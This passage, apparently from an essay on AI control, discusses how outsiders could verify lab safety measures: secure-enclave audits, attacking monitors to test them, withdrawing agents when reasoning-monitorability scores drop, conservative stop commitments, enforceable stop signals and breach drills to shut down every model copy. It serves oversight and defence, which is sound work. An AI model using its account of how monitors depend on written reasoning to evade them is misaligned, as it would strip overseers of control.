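A company that relies on control asks outsiders to believe that its measures are sufficient and that it applies them. The second claim is easier to verify. At ControlConf in April 2026, Tanya Verma described how auditors could use secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of computer hardware. An outside organisation could run its own auditing agents next to a company's model and get tamper-proof evidence of what had run, without seeing the company's work. Such a system could have exposed the missing monitors at OpenAI or the missing filters at Anthropic, if it had covered those uses. It could not show how well a monitor worked, so outsiders would still have to test the measures by attacking them, as David Rein did at Anthropic.

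Companies may be more willing to cooperate on verification than on other research. Song and colleagues compare such cooperation to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. They also want secure facilities where outsiders can test a model thoroughly without risking its theft.

Companies could also say in advance what would make them stop. Greenblatt and Larsen want a company to measure how close its models are to the limits of control and to watch for when they cross them. Some warning signs can already be measured. Bowen Baker's team at OpenAI is publishing tests of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Much of today's monitoring depends on that reasoning, so a company could promise to withdraw an agent from sensitive work if its score on these tests fell below a stated level.

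Estimates of Anthropic's progress ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so the company could defend saying either that its progress had doubled or that it hadn't. A promise to act once a company can no longer rule out a doubling would be harder to evade than a promise to act once progress has doubled. If the top of the range is always one and a half times the central estimate, as it was here, the company would have to act once the central estimate reached about 1.33. It would sometimes stop unnecessarily, but it would be more likely to stop in time. OpenAI applied a rule of this kind when it rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability.

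Li and colleagues list five properties that would let people enforce a decision to stop. Control signals should override the agent's task, arrive in time to interrupt it, bind the agent while it is running, stay in force through later steps, and leave a record that others can inspect. They do not claim that anyone has built a system with all five.

Since any control measure may fail, a company also needs to prepare for a breach. It should know where every copy of a model is running, who can shut them all down, and which older model could take over essential work in the meantime. It can rehearse by staging a breach without warning its staff and timing how long they take to stop every copy. By the rule of three, 30 drills without a late response would show with about 95% confidence that the chance of a late one is at most 10%. A company that rehearsed weekly would need about seven months to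 establish even that limit.
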